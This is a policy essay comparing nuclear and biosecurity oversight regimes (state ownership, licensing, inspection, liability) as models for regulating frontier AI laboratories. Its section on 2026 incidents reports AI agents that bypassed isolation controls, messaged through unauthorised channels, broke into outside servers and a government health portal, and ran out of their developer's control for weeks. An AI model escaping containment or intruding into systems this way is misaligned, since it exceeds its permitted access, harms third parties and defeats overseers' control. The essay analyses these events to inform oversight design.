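# Government Oversight Models for Frontier AI Laboratories, Drawn from Biosecurity and Nuclear Governance

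## What government oversight of a dangerous laboratory consists of

Government oversight of dangerous research consists of the rules and institutions a state uses to limit what a laboratory may do when an accident, theft or bad decision there could hurt people outside. The United States has built several oversight systems since the 1940s, most of them for nuclear energy and pathogens. At various times, federal agencies have owned the laboratories, licensed them, kept a register of who holds dangerous materials, attached safety rules to research grants and reviewed experiments before they began. Since 2023, researchers and members of Congress have proposed similar oversight of the companies that build the most powerful AI systems.

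These companies, called frontier developers or frontier laboratories, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of these companies, also counts firms that significantly extend what an existing model can do. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They say "could" because many of the precautions they propose have to be in place before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They concede that the definition is too imprecise to write into a regulation.

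"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" gives three reasons for treating frontier AI models as a special case. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, a company cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once the public has it, and copies can spread fast through theft, leaks or open publication. Most of these problems would be familiar to someone who runs a pathogen laboratory, and the paper's list of dangerous abilities includes helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon.

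Guha, Lawrence and colleagues are wary of the parallel in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They recall the alarm over synthetic biology in 2010, when Congress held a hearing and commentators feared that amateurs would soon make pathogens at home, which did not happen. They also found that browsing Wikipedia gave a would-be bioterrorist much the same pointers as the chatbots in a widely reported MIT exercise. That was a reasonable point about the chatbots of 2023, but it has little bearing on the events of 2026, in which no malicious user was asking a chatbot for advice.

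### The incidents of 2026

In that year AI models that companies were running internally got into computer systems belonging to other people.

The largest case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website on which developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, the company was testing how well several models could break into software. The models bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet, exchanged messages through unauthorised channels, and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's servers. The model chiefly responsible was one that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. One of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May,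 but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what had happened. According to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, investigators inside and outside the company agree that it lost control of more than 1,200 agents for weeks, and that some of them carried out the attack.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. In these tests, the model has to break into a fictional company's network, and its instructions said it had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the model did have access because Anthropic and an outside testing firm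 had misunderstood each other about the set-up. One model carried on even after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning, but the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The remaining case dates from June but became public only in September. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that the responsible agency keeps for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's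 office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI reported no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the company's delay had deeply disappointed him.

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", while Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. The difference matters to a regulator because an inspector with a checklist could have found an open internet connection, but would have had much more trouble finding the software flaws that OpenAI's models exploited, since some of those were unknown to anyone. In all the cases, the models ran without the full safeguards that the companies put on their public products, and no government was the first to find the breach.

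### Seven instruments

A government that wants a say in such work can choose among instruments of very different strength. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Voluntary standards: practices that a company adopts by choice, as a toaster maker does when it pays a private laboratory to test its product for a safety mark.
2. Disclosure: a duty to tell the government or the public certain facts, such as the annual and quarterly financial reports of companies on the stock exchange.
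3. Audit: an examination of a company's practices and claims by an outsider, on the model of the accountant who checks those financial reports.
4. Registration: a duty to tell an authority who you are and what you hold, as car owners do when they get number plates.
5. Licensing: a rule that an activity is forbidden until a public authority has approved it, which is why nobody may drive before passing a test.
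6. Prior approval of single experiments: a duty to get permission for each particular piece of work, even for people already entitled to do work of that kind. A licensed builder still needs a permit for each house.
7. State ownership: the government owns the facility and directs its work through budgets and orders, as with the post office.

The order is only approximate. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", and such an audit would constrain a company more than a registration form would. Real regimes also combine instruments. The Federal Select Agent Program, which covers the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, is classed as registration but also imposes handling rules, security vetting and inspections.

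Licensing requires a company to get the government's approval before it proceeds. Under lighter forms of oversight, the company may go ahead, and the government learns of its work sooner or later. Anderljung and colleagues make the same distinction: fines and public reprimands punish a breach after the fact, whereas a licence gives the authority a chance to prevent it. They would reserve licences for the highest-risk AI work, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. In 2023, they thought that licensing the models of that time could prove excessive.

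Guha and colleagues find practical problems with four of the instruments. Disclosure rules may require information that nobody can collect. Registration criteria may fail to track risk, and companies may evade them. Auditors need uniform criteria and independence from the firms they examine. Licensing needs standards that hold for every use of a model, which are hard to write. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief on the same research, says licensing also requires a dedicated agency and clear criteria, which would take months if not years to establish. It adds that the burden may fall hardest on poorer firms and leave the market to a few rich ones. The delay seems more a reason to start early than to forgo licensing. The advantage to large companies is more serious, because it would persist however competent the agency was. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies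 for smaller developers, which might reduce this advantage.

A government can tighten oversight in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a sequence of requirements for training runs, the long and expensive computations that produce new models. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run. Later they would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the run is safe enough to go ahead, like those nuclear plant operators prepare. Eventually they might need approval for each run, as regulators already approve certain high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches one at a time.

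### Research and product

Any of these instruments can apply to research or to products. Research oversight governs which experiments a laboratory may run, with which materials and behind which barriers, while product oversight governs what it may release. Drug approval is a familiar example of product oversight, since a company may not sell a medicine until the regulator has seen the test results.

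Nuclear regulation mostly applies to the facility, while biological regulation mostly applies to the organism and the work done with it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that a developer must meet requirements for both building and operating a reactor; the electricity it produces needs no separate safety approval. The select agent rules apply to anyone who possesses a listed pathogen, including scientists who will never sell anything.

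Proposals for AI often fail to distinguish research from product. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues for a scheme in which the developer must make a safety case for a model's release before development begins. The company would have to defend a product that does not yet exist, and the scheme leaves open what it may do with the model before release. Anderljung and colleagues draw the distinction more carefully, separating a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. They give several reasons why the deployment licence may not be enough: thieves can take a model before its release, companies test models on a small scale and use them internally long before the public sees them, and some models never go on sale.

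OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face case was internal, so a rule requiring approval only before release would never have applied to it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

Research oversight and product oversight can also conflict. Product oversight calls for tests of dangerous abilities before release, and the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's three incidents happened during such tests. Anthropic runs these tests without its usual safeguards so that it can measure what the underlying model can do. A government that demanded more testing but ignored the test environment would increase the danger inside the laboratory in order to reduce the danger outside it. Anthropic now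 argues that test environments increasingly need to meet the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

The United States has no federal licence of either kind in December 2026. The executive order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump signed on 2 June allows developers to give the government early access to new models but does not require them to, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause saying that the order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developers. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs, according to Tech Policy Press. The accord that six technology executives signed with Trump in September is also voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on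 preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, found several bills and drafts in Congress, no clear consensus on what a law should contain, and a number of states passing their own laws.

### Six questions for any regime

We learn little about a regime from knowing that it is a licensing regime. Six further questions help explain how it works, and they apply equally to a reactor, a virus collection and an AI company.

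An oversight rule needs a trigger that determines what it covers. A poorly chosen trigger misses the hazard or leaves the regulator with too many harmless cases. Possessing a listed agent triggers the select agent rules. For AI, Anderljung and colleagues suggest starting with models whose training used more than some very large amount of computing power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Representative Jayapal's plan for federal charters, which would sort companies by market value.

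The decision-maker may be an agency, a committee at the institution, the operator itself or even the legislature. Under Jayapal's framework, which is not yet a bill, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate.

Inspectors can be government staff, private auditors, or experts from rival operators. How useful any inspection is depends a good deal on whether the inspectors see the laboratory's internal records or only what the company chooses to publish.

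Sanctions range from public embarrassment to fines to the loss of a licence. Some laws also allow sanctions against individuals. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, can bar people from serving as directors of public companies.

Taxpayers may fund the regulator, or operators may fund it through fees, as Jayapal proposes. Compliance has its own costs, which are hardest for small laboratories to bear.

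*What happened when it failed?* The answer should cover how long the operator took to notice, whom it told, and when the news reached someone with the power to act. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took nearly two months to record the breach and about another month to report it, and the warning went to an inbox for tips from the public.

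## The Atomic Energy Commission: research owned by the government

State ownership is the strongest of these instruments, and the United States once applied it to a whole field of research. From 1946 to 1954, the federal government owned the country's bomb-making material and the plants that produced it, and it controlled who could learn how they worked. Companies and universities did much of the work under contract, mostly on government property.

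The arrangement grew out of the Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. The Army set up secret sites to design the bomb (Los Alamos, New Mexico), enrich uranium (Oak Ridge, Tennessee) and make plutonium (Hanford, Washington). After the war, Congress had to decide who would run them. President Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that August, and at the start of 1947 the Army handed the sites over to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

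### The Act of 1946

Five commissioners ran the AEC. The President appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The armed forces kept a strong influence through a liaison committee from the War and Navy Departments. The committee had a right to know about everything with a military application. It could take a disagreement to the heads of those departments and, if either agreed, to the President. The commission could make weapons only with the President's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year.

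The commission became the exclusive owner of all facilities for producing fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, except research facilities it judged too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. All fissionable material in the country also became the commission's property, whoever had made it, in return for just compensation. The commission could lend the material to researchers and doctors, so long as nobody got enough for a weapon, and had to take it back from anyone who ignored its safety standards. Private firms could still mine uranium ore, but anyone who bought or sold more than a trivial quantity needed a licence.

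So state ownership depended on what a facility could produce. The computing threshold that Anderljung and colleagues suggest for AI has the same purpose, since it would exempt small laboratories and cover those that might build something catastrophic. The nuclear threshold was much easier to set because physicists knew roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas nobody knows how much computing power makes a model dangerous.

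The Act restricted research less than this may suggest. It directed the commission to fund research at private and public institutions, and it barred the commission from using the funding contracts to prohibit publication beyond what the law already prohibited.

The 1946 Act made a whole category of information secret by default, whereas American documents normally become secret only when an official decides they should be. This category, called Restricted Data, covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the commission had decided was safe to publish. A physicist working at home who found a better way to enrich uranium would have held secret information before any official had heard of it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". She could not have patented the method, and she would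 have had 60 days to report it to the commission. Anyone who passed Restricted Data to a foreign country faced up to 20 years in prison, or death if the aim was to injure the United States and the jury recommended it. Contractors had to promise in writing that no employee would see such data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had investigated that person's "character, associations, and loyalty".

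According to *Security Classification of Information*, Congress was carrying on the rigid controls of the Manhattan Project. Those controls had already failed badly when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos with official approval, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design in 1945. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. The government also found it hard to enforce secrecy at birth against people who had never worked for it. In 1979 it got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case when a newspaper published similar information. The rules worked much better at keeping companies out of the field.

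Under an AI version of the Act, the government would own the largest computing clusters and the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Universities could borrow small models. A new training method would be secret from the moment someone thought of it. Advocates of a Manhattan Project for AI usually mean something different, such as the programme for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI that War on the Rocks quotes from a 2024 report to Congress.

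### How a contractor-operated laboratory works

The commission kept the wartime model of government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories, in which the government owns the site and equipment and a company or university employs the staff under contract. This meant that thousands of scientists did not have to become civil servants. The University of California had run Los Alamos since 1943, and the chemical company DuPont had built and run Hanford. The 1946 Act set minimum terms for production contracts. The contractor could not subcontract without permission and had to report on its activities, accept frequent inspection by commission employees, and follow the commission's safety and security rules.

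The contractor hires and pays the scientists. This frees the laboratory from civil service pay scales and lets the government replace the management without losing the staff. When the Los Alamos contract changed hands in 2006 and again in 2018, most people kept their jobs under the new employer.

The government bears nearly all the liability for a nuclear accident. The Army promised to cover DuPont's losses during the war, and since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has allowed the government to indemnify its nuclear contractors, paying the public's claims for them. Few firms would have taken the work otherwise, but a contractor that will never pay for the worst accident has less reason to prevent it. Congress tried to correct this in 1988 by letting the Department of Energy, which had inherited the sites, fine contractors that broke nuclear safety rules. However, it exempted several operators,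 including the University of California.

The government reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and pays a fee on top. DuPont asked for a fee of one dollar. Later contracts commonly based some or all of the fee on federal officials' rating of the contractor's performance that year. Such a fee can reward safety or output, depending on what the officials choose to rate.

The federal official in charge of the contract and the contractor's managers can each order work to stop. Under current rules, a worker may also refuse a task that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All of them work for the government or its contractor, so the arrangement is weakest when the government badly wants the work done.

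### Why Congress let companies in

The monopoly on civilian nuclear technology lasted eight years. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, attributes its end mainly to fear of falling behind other countries. The United States had no urgent need for nuclear electricity in the early 1950s, but Britain was making progress and officials thought the Soviet Union might develop it first. In 1953 Thomas Murray, a commissioner, warned that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race". Officials also wanted to show that the technology used to destroy two cities could be put to good use.

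Industry executives told Congress in 1953 that they could make no progress while the secrecy rules kept them from the technical data. Congress responded with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which ended the government's monopoly on technical data and allowed private firms to build and own reactors under licence. The government still owned the fuel and lent it to the firms.

The 1954 Act required the AEC to continue making weapons, encourage a private nuclear industry and protect the public from that industry. Walker calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". He was the official historian of the agency that later took over the regulating, so he had little reason to flatter the AEC, but he credits its staff with writing careful rules. In his view, the commissioners found it easier to assume that somebody would solve the safety problems than that somebody would build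 the reactors.

In January 1956, a group of electricity companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts found too little information to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. In August, the commission voted three to one to grant a conditional permit. It refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and it offered the report to the congressional committee that oversaw it only if the members would keep it confidential.

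The committee's staff then considered giving promotion and regulation to separate agencies. They advised against it, mostly because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit enough qualified people. Congress settled for requiring public hearings and publication of the experts' reports.

### Why Congress split the commission

By the late 1960s utilities were ordering larger reactors, and the AEC's own experts worried that a molten core in one might break out of the containment building. Safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling system, which pumps water into the core if a pipe breaks. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's test site in Idaho tested such a system on a small, electrically heated model of a reactor. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

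The model was crude, with a core nine inches long compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the AEC's regulatory staff had grounds for saying that the result did not show existing designs were unsafe. The agency's handling of the results did more damage than the test. It tried to keep them from the public and for a time from Congress, then rushed out interim rules in the hope of avoiding a debate. Walker also reports that the AEC had been diverting money from safety research on existing reactors to its favoured project, the fast breeder.

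Another dispute began in 1969, when John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the AEC-funded Livermore laboratory in California, argued that if everyone in the country received the radiation dose the AEC permitted, 17,000 more people would get cancer each year. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Most specialists thought these estimates far too high, and actual emissions were a small fraction of the limit. The AEC nevertheless proposed in 1971 to cut permissible emissions roughly a hundredfold. Many critics were unmoved because they doubted that the agency would enforce the new limits. The AEC probably had the stronger scientific argument, but people distrusted it because it had long promoted the industry.

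President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the official history of the commission's breakup, records that two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulation of civilian reactors. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons work, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. An NRC blog post (2014) credits the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". The agency is judging its own founding, though the principle behind the split is sound enough.

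Congress did not apply the principle to Los Alamos, Hanford and the other weapons sites. The agency that ran them kept them and continued to write and enforce its own safety rules. The law still describes the Secretary of Energy as "operator and regulator" of these facilities, as quoted in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a presentation by a department official (Sosson, 2026).

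### The safety record of the weapons sites

The first well-known accidents predate the AEC. On 21 August 1945, the Los Alamos physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium to see how near he could bring it to a chain reaction. He dropped a brick on it, received a burst of radiation and died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946, his colleague Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same plutonium, using a screwdriver to hold the gap open. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later. The laboratory then switched from doing these experiments by hand to doing them by remote control.

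Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* argues that regulation would probably do little for AI safety, because nuclear accidents happened even though states developed the technology, which made it easier to control than AI. This argument treats government ownership as if it were regulation. The government owned Los Alamos in 1945, but no independent regulator had any say over what Daghlian and Slotin did with the plutonium. Their deaths are evidence against relying on ownership, but they are almost no evidence about what an outside regulator could have achieved.

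Hanford did harm on a far larger scale. Its reactors and chemical plants made most of the plutonium for the American arsenal and left behind about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks. The older tanks have leaked roughly a million gallons into the soil. Some releases were deliberate. In December 1949, in an experiment now known as the Green Run, the operators released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine from a stack, several hundred times what escaped in the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident. People living downwind found out in 1986, when the Department of Energy made thousands of pages of old records public. Because operations at Hanford were secret by law, the AEC could keep the release quiet for 37 years, which a private company could hardly have done.

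Cary's *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* calls the site the most contaminated in the Western Hemisphere. She reports that in 2026 the department restructured the citizens' board advising on the clean-up, and that White House officials were due to pick its 20 members from 25 applicants. Local groups had previously nominated their own representatives, which helped keep the board independent. Under the new rules, the board will also stop advising the state and federal environmental regulators that oversee the work.

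Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, is the clearest case of the federal government failing to police its own site. On 6 June 1989, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell International, the contractor, pleaded guilty in March 1992 to ten violations of hazardous waste and clean water laws and paid a fine of $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals at the company or at the federal department that was supposed to supervise it.

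The raid was possible only because environmental law had come to cover the weapons sites. The department had maintained for years that the Atomic Energy Act exempted them from the federal hazardous waste law, until a court in Tennessee ruled otherwise in 1984. The inspectors who caught Rockwell worked for agencies outside the department and enforced a statute that had nothing to do with weapons.

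### A safety board without power to give orders

Congress had already created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 to oversee the Department of Energy. The board is an independent agency led by five experts whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, cites a Library of Congress study that found that the urgency of nuclear deterrence had put production ahead of safety. The civilian reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had also made lawmakers doubt that the department could supervise itself.

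The board has about 110 staff to watch roughly 100 facilities at ten sites, with resident inspectors at five of the sites. It can investigate accidents and dangerous practices, hold hearings, and send the Secretary of Energy formal recommendations, which it must publish and the Secretary must answer in writing. But it cannot issue regulations, impose fines or shut anything down.

The board's latest recommendation at the time of the audit, from January 2024, concerned the movement of radioactive material around Los Alamos. The board had found that the site's safety analysis left out plausible accidents, such as a truck going off a cliff. This work is useful, and a public letter can move an official who wants to avoid embarrassment. According to AllGov's undated profile, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, the department had never formally rejected a recommendation. But a department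 can accept a recommendation and still be slow to act on it. In April 2026, the board wrote to ask how the department planned to finish the remaining work on earlier recommendations (DNFSB, 2026).

The board also depends on politicians to fill its seats. It lost its quorum of three in January 2025. GAO warned that after a year without a quorum, the board would no longer be able to issue formal recommendations or hold hearings, and could offer only informal advice. By late October 2025, it had one member left (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*).

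Since then it has also been losing access to information. The law requires the department and its contractors to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, people and records. The department first tried to narrow this access with an internal order in 2018, and Congress responded by limiting the Secretary's power to refuse it, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign organisation. In a letter to Congress of 10 July 2026, the board listed new refusals (DNFSB, 2026). In January, for example, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that runs the weapons programme, stopped sending the board regular safety reports from the Nevada test site and did not tell its staff.

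ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* (2026) reports eight explicit denials in the first half of the year, some of which withdrew access the board had long held. As a result, the board could not review the electrical testers at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, where a stray current could reach a nuclear explosive. The dispute was still going on in late November. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the board has also requested schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases but has not received them.

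The department can refuse because it owns the sites and decides who enters them and who reads their records. Congress wanted that control in 1946 and largely got it, although spies still obtained secrets. But the same control let the AEC hide the Green Run from the people downwind, and it now lets the department keep out the only federal agency that independently reviews nuclear safety at these sites. If the government took over an AI laboratory, the laboratory would need an outside inspector with the authority to stop work and a right of entry that the new owner could not withdraw.

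## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission: licences, inspectors and shared liability

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees reactors that utilities and other companies own, build and run. Each company needs the NRC's permission to start construction and to load fuel. The NRC was created so that reactors would have a regulator that neither sells electricity nor makes bombs. Its inspectors have a right of entry to the reactor sites, while the safety board for the weapons sites has been losing that right.

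### One reactor from application to shutdown

Regulators have used most of their powers on Davis-Besse, a reactor on Lake Erie about 20 miles from Toledo. Toledo Edison applied to build it in 1969, when the AEC still issued licences.

A company that wants a construction permit submits a safety analysis report, the American counterpart of what British regulators call a safety case. The report describes the site and the design, and analyses a set of possible accidents, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe. Government engineers check the analysis, send back questions and publish their own evaluation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, also reviews the application. The AEC had withheld this committee's 1956 report on another Lake Erie reactor.

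A public hearing follows, usually before a lawyer and two technical experts. People who live nearby can take part if they raise a specific objection to the application, but general opposition to nuclear power is not enough.

The AEC issued the construction permit in March 1971, and building took six years. The company then had to submit a final safety analysis, and the NRC granted a 40-year operating licence in April 1977. Such a licence comes with technical specifications, which set numerical limits and deadlines. At many plants, for example, operators must start shutting the reactor down if they can't repair a broken emergency generator within 72 hours, and no official has to order it. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for a single licence covering both construction and operation. The NRC then checks before fuel loading that the finished plant matches the approved design.

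In 1978 the NRC began stationing resident inspectors, who are federal employees, in offices at power plants. The NRC's rules entitle them to the same immediate access as regular staff and forbid the company to warn anyone that an inspector is coming. An embedded evaluator at an AI company would have a similar position, but without a federal rule the company could withdraw access at any time.

Since 2000 the NRC has colour-coded inspection findings by how much each problem adds to the yearly chance of reactor core damage. Green means less than one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red anything higher. Worse colours bring more inspections and more senior attention. The NRC can also impose fines, which in 2026 may reach $372,240 per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026). A large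 reactor can generate around $1 million of electricity a day, so its owner has more to lose from a shutdown than from a fine.

The NRC can order an immediate shutdown. It did so in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on shift. In late 2001 it nearly shut down Davis-Besse. Inspectors had found cracks in the lids of similar reactors, and the NRC wanted the remaining plants checked by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, preferred to wait for the next refuelling. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order but then agreed to let the plant run until 16 February 2002.

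In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. A steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the cooling water. The company had photographs from 2000 showing rust-red deposits on the lid, and the NRC's inspectors at the plant had missed the corrosion. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The reactor stayed shut for two years. The NRC rated the failure red and fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, and the company later agreed to pay $28 million to settle a criminal case over false statements to the regulator.

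The NRC had every formal power it needed at Davis-Besse, but it lacked accurate information from the company and was reluctant to act on suspicion when doing so would cost the owner millions. An AI regulator with the same powers would face both problems.

### How to estimate the risk of an accident that rarely happens

The NRC had based its Davis-Besse decision partly on a risk estimate that Congress's auditors later found to be flawed and too low. Such estimates come from a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers start with something that can go wrong, list the safety systems that would then have to work, and estimate how often each one fails. They multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in a damaged core, then add the results.

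Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in 25 years. It has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, there is a one in ten chance that nobody restores power before the core overheats. Treating the two generator failures as independent, the yearly probability of core damage by this path is:

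1/25 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1 in 625,000

Now suppose that one time in 500 a shared cause, such as bad fuel or a flood, disables both generators. The yearly probability rises to roughly one in 104,000, six times the earlier figure. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the analyst has thought of the shared causes. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami flooded almost all the emergency generators at once.

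The NRC's benchmark for a whole reactor is one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 94 operating reactors in the United States. If all of them just met the benchmark, there would be, on average, one event about every 106 years, and the chance of at least one in any 40-year period would be about 31 percent. Most plants' own studies give lower risks than the benchmark, and a damaged core need not harm the public if the containment building holds, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979.

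American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years. The benchmark rate implies half an accident over that time, and the country has had one at a large commercial plant, Three Mile Island. (Including the fast breeder that the AEC approved in 1956, where some of the fuel melted in 1966, would make two.) One accident is very weak evidence about the rate, because it is compatible with anything from about one accident in 900 reactor-years to one in 200,000.

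The estimates therefore rest on records of much smaller failures. Plants typically test each emergency generator once a month by starting it. With at least two generators at each of 94 reactors, operators carry out more than 2,000 test starts a year. They must also report significant events to the NRC, and the industry shares data on broken pumps and valves. The blogger aashishreddy, in an undated essay on insurance and AI, writes that reactor designs were relatively stable and that physics limited how they could fail. Pump records from ten years ago therefore still provide some evidence about how pumps perform today.

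The first full risk study of American reactors appeared in 1975, after the government had licensed more than 50 of them. Until then, regulators had relied on fixed rules that required a plant to withstand a set list of accidents, with several barriers between the fuel and the public. Reviewers complained in 1978 that the study understated its own uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. The Three Mile Island accident two months later began with the kind of small leak that the study had identified as an important danger.

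### The Price-Anderson Act

No insurer would sell a company unlimited cover for an accident that might happen once in a century and cost tens of billions of dollars. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 so that companies would build reactors anyway. Besides protecting the government's own contractors, the Act originally combined each reactor owner's private insurance with a government promise to pay damages above it, up to a limit. In 1975 Congress amended the Act so that all owners of large commercial reactors would help pay for an accident at any one of them. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the scheme works now:

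1. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance, the most that the market offers.
2. If damage to the public exceeds $500 million, every large reactor's owner pays an equal share of the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. Owners pay this "retrospective premium" only after an accident.
3. If that is still too little, a surcharge of 5 percent raises the maximum to about $165.9 million per reactor.

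With 95 reactors in the scheme, the total is about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would have to decide whether to pay more, and the Act does not specify a funding source. Federal regulations (eCFR) limit each owner's payments to $24.7 million per reactor in any year. If an accident caused $10 billion of damage, the insurers would pay the first $500 million and owners would owe $100 million per reactor, spread over more than four years. An owner who does not maintain the required cover can lose the licence.

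The Act also makes it easier for victims to sue. Operators bear all the liability, and after a severe release they must give up most of their legal defences, so a victim does not have to show that the operator was careless.

The scheme has never been tested on this scale. The largest claims came from Three Mile Island, where insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They paid about $71 million in all, and according to the NRC the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that Fukushima caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion.

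Opponents call the liability cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of insuring against its worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims are guaranteed money that ordinary lawsuits might provide much later or not at all. Both claims seem right to me, since the public gets quick compensation up to the cap and carries the risk beyond it.

The scheme's effect on safety is less clear. aashishreddy argues that shared payments gave every operator a reason to care about every other operator's practices. In his account, this is partly why the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after Three Mile Island. Insurers also send engineers to inspect plants. But an owner whose reactor melts down owes no larger retrospective premium than an owner who had no part in the accident. The owner would also lose the reactor, which is probably the stronger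 reason to be careful.

### Cost, delay and the reforms since 2024

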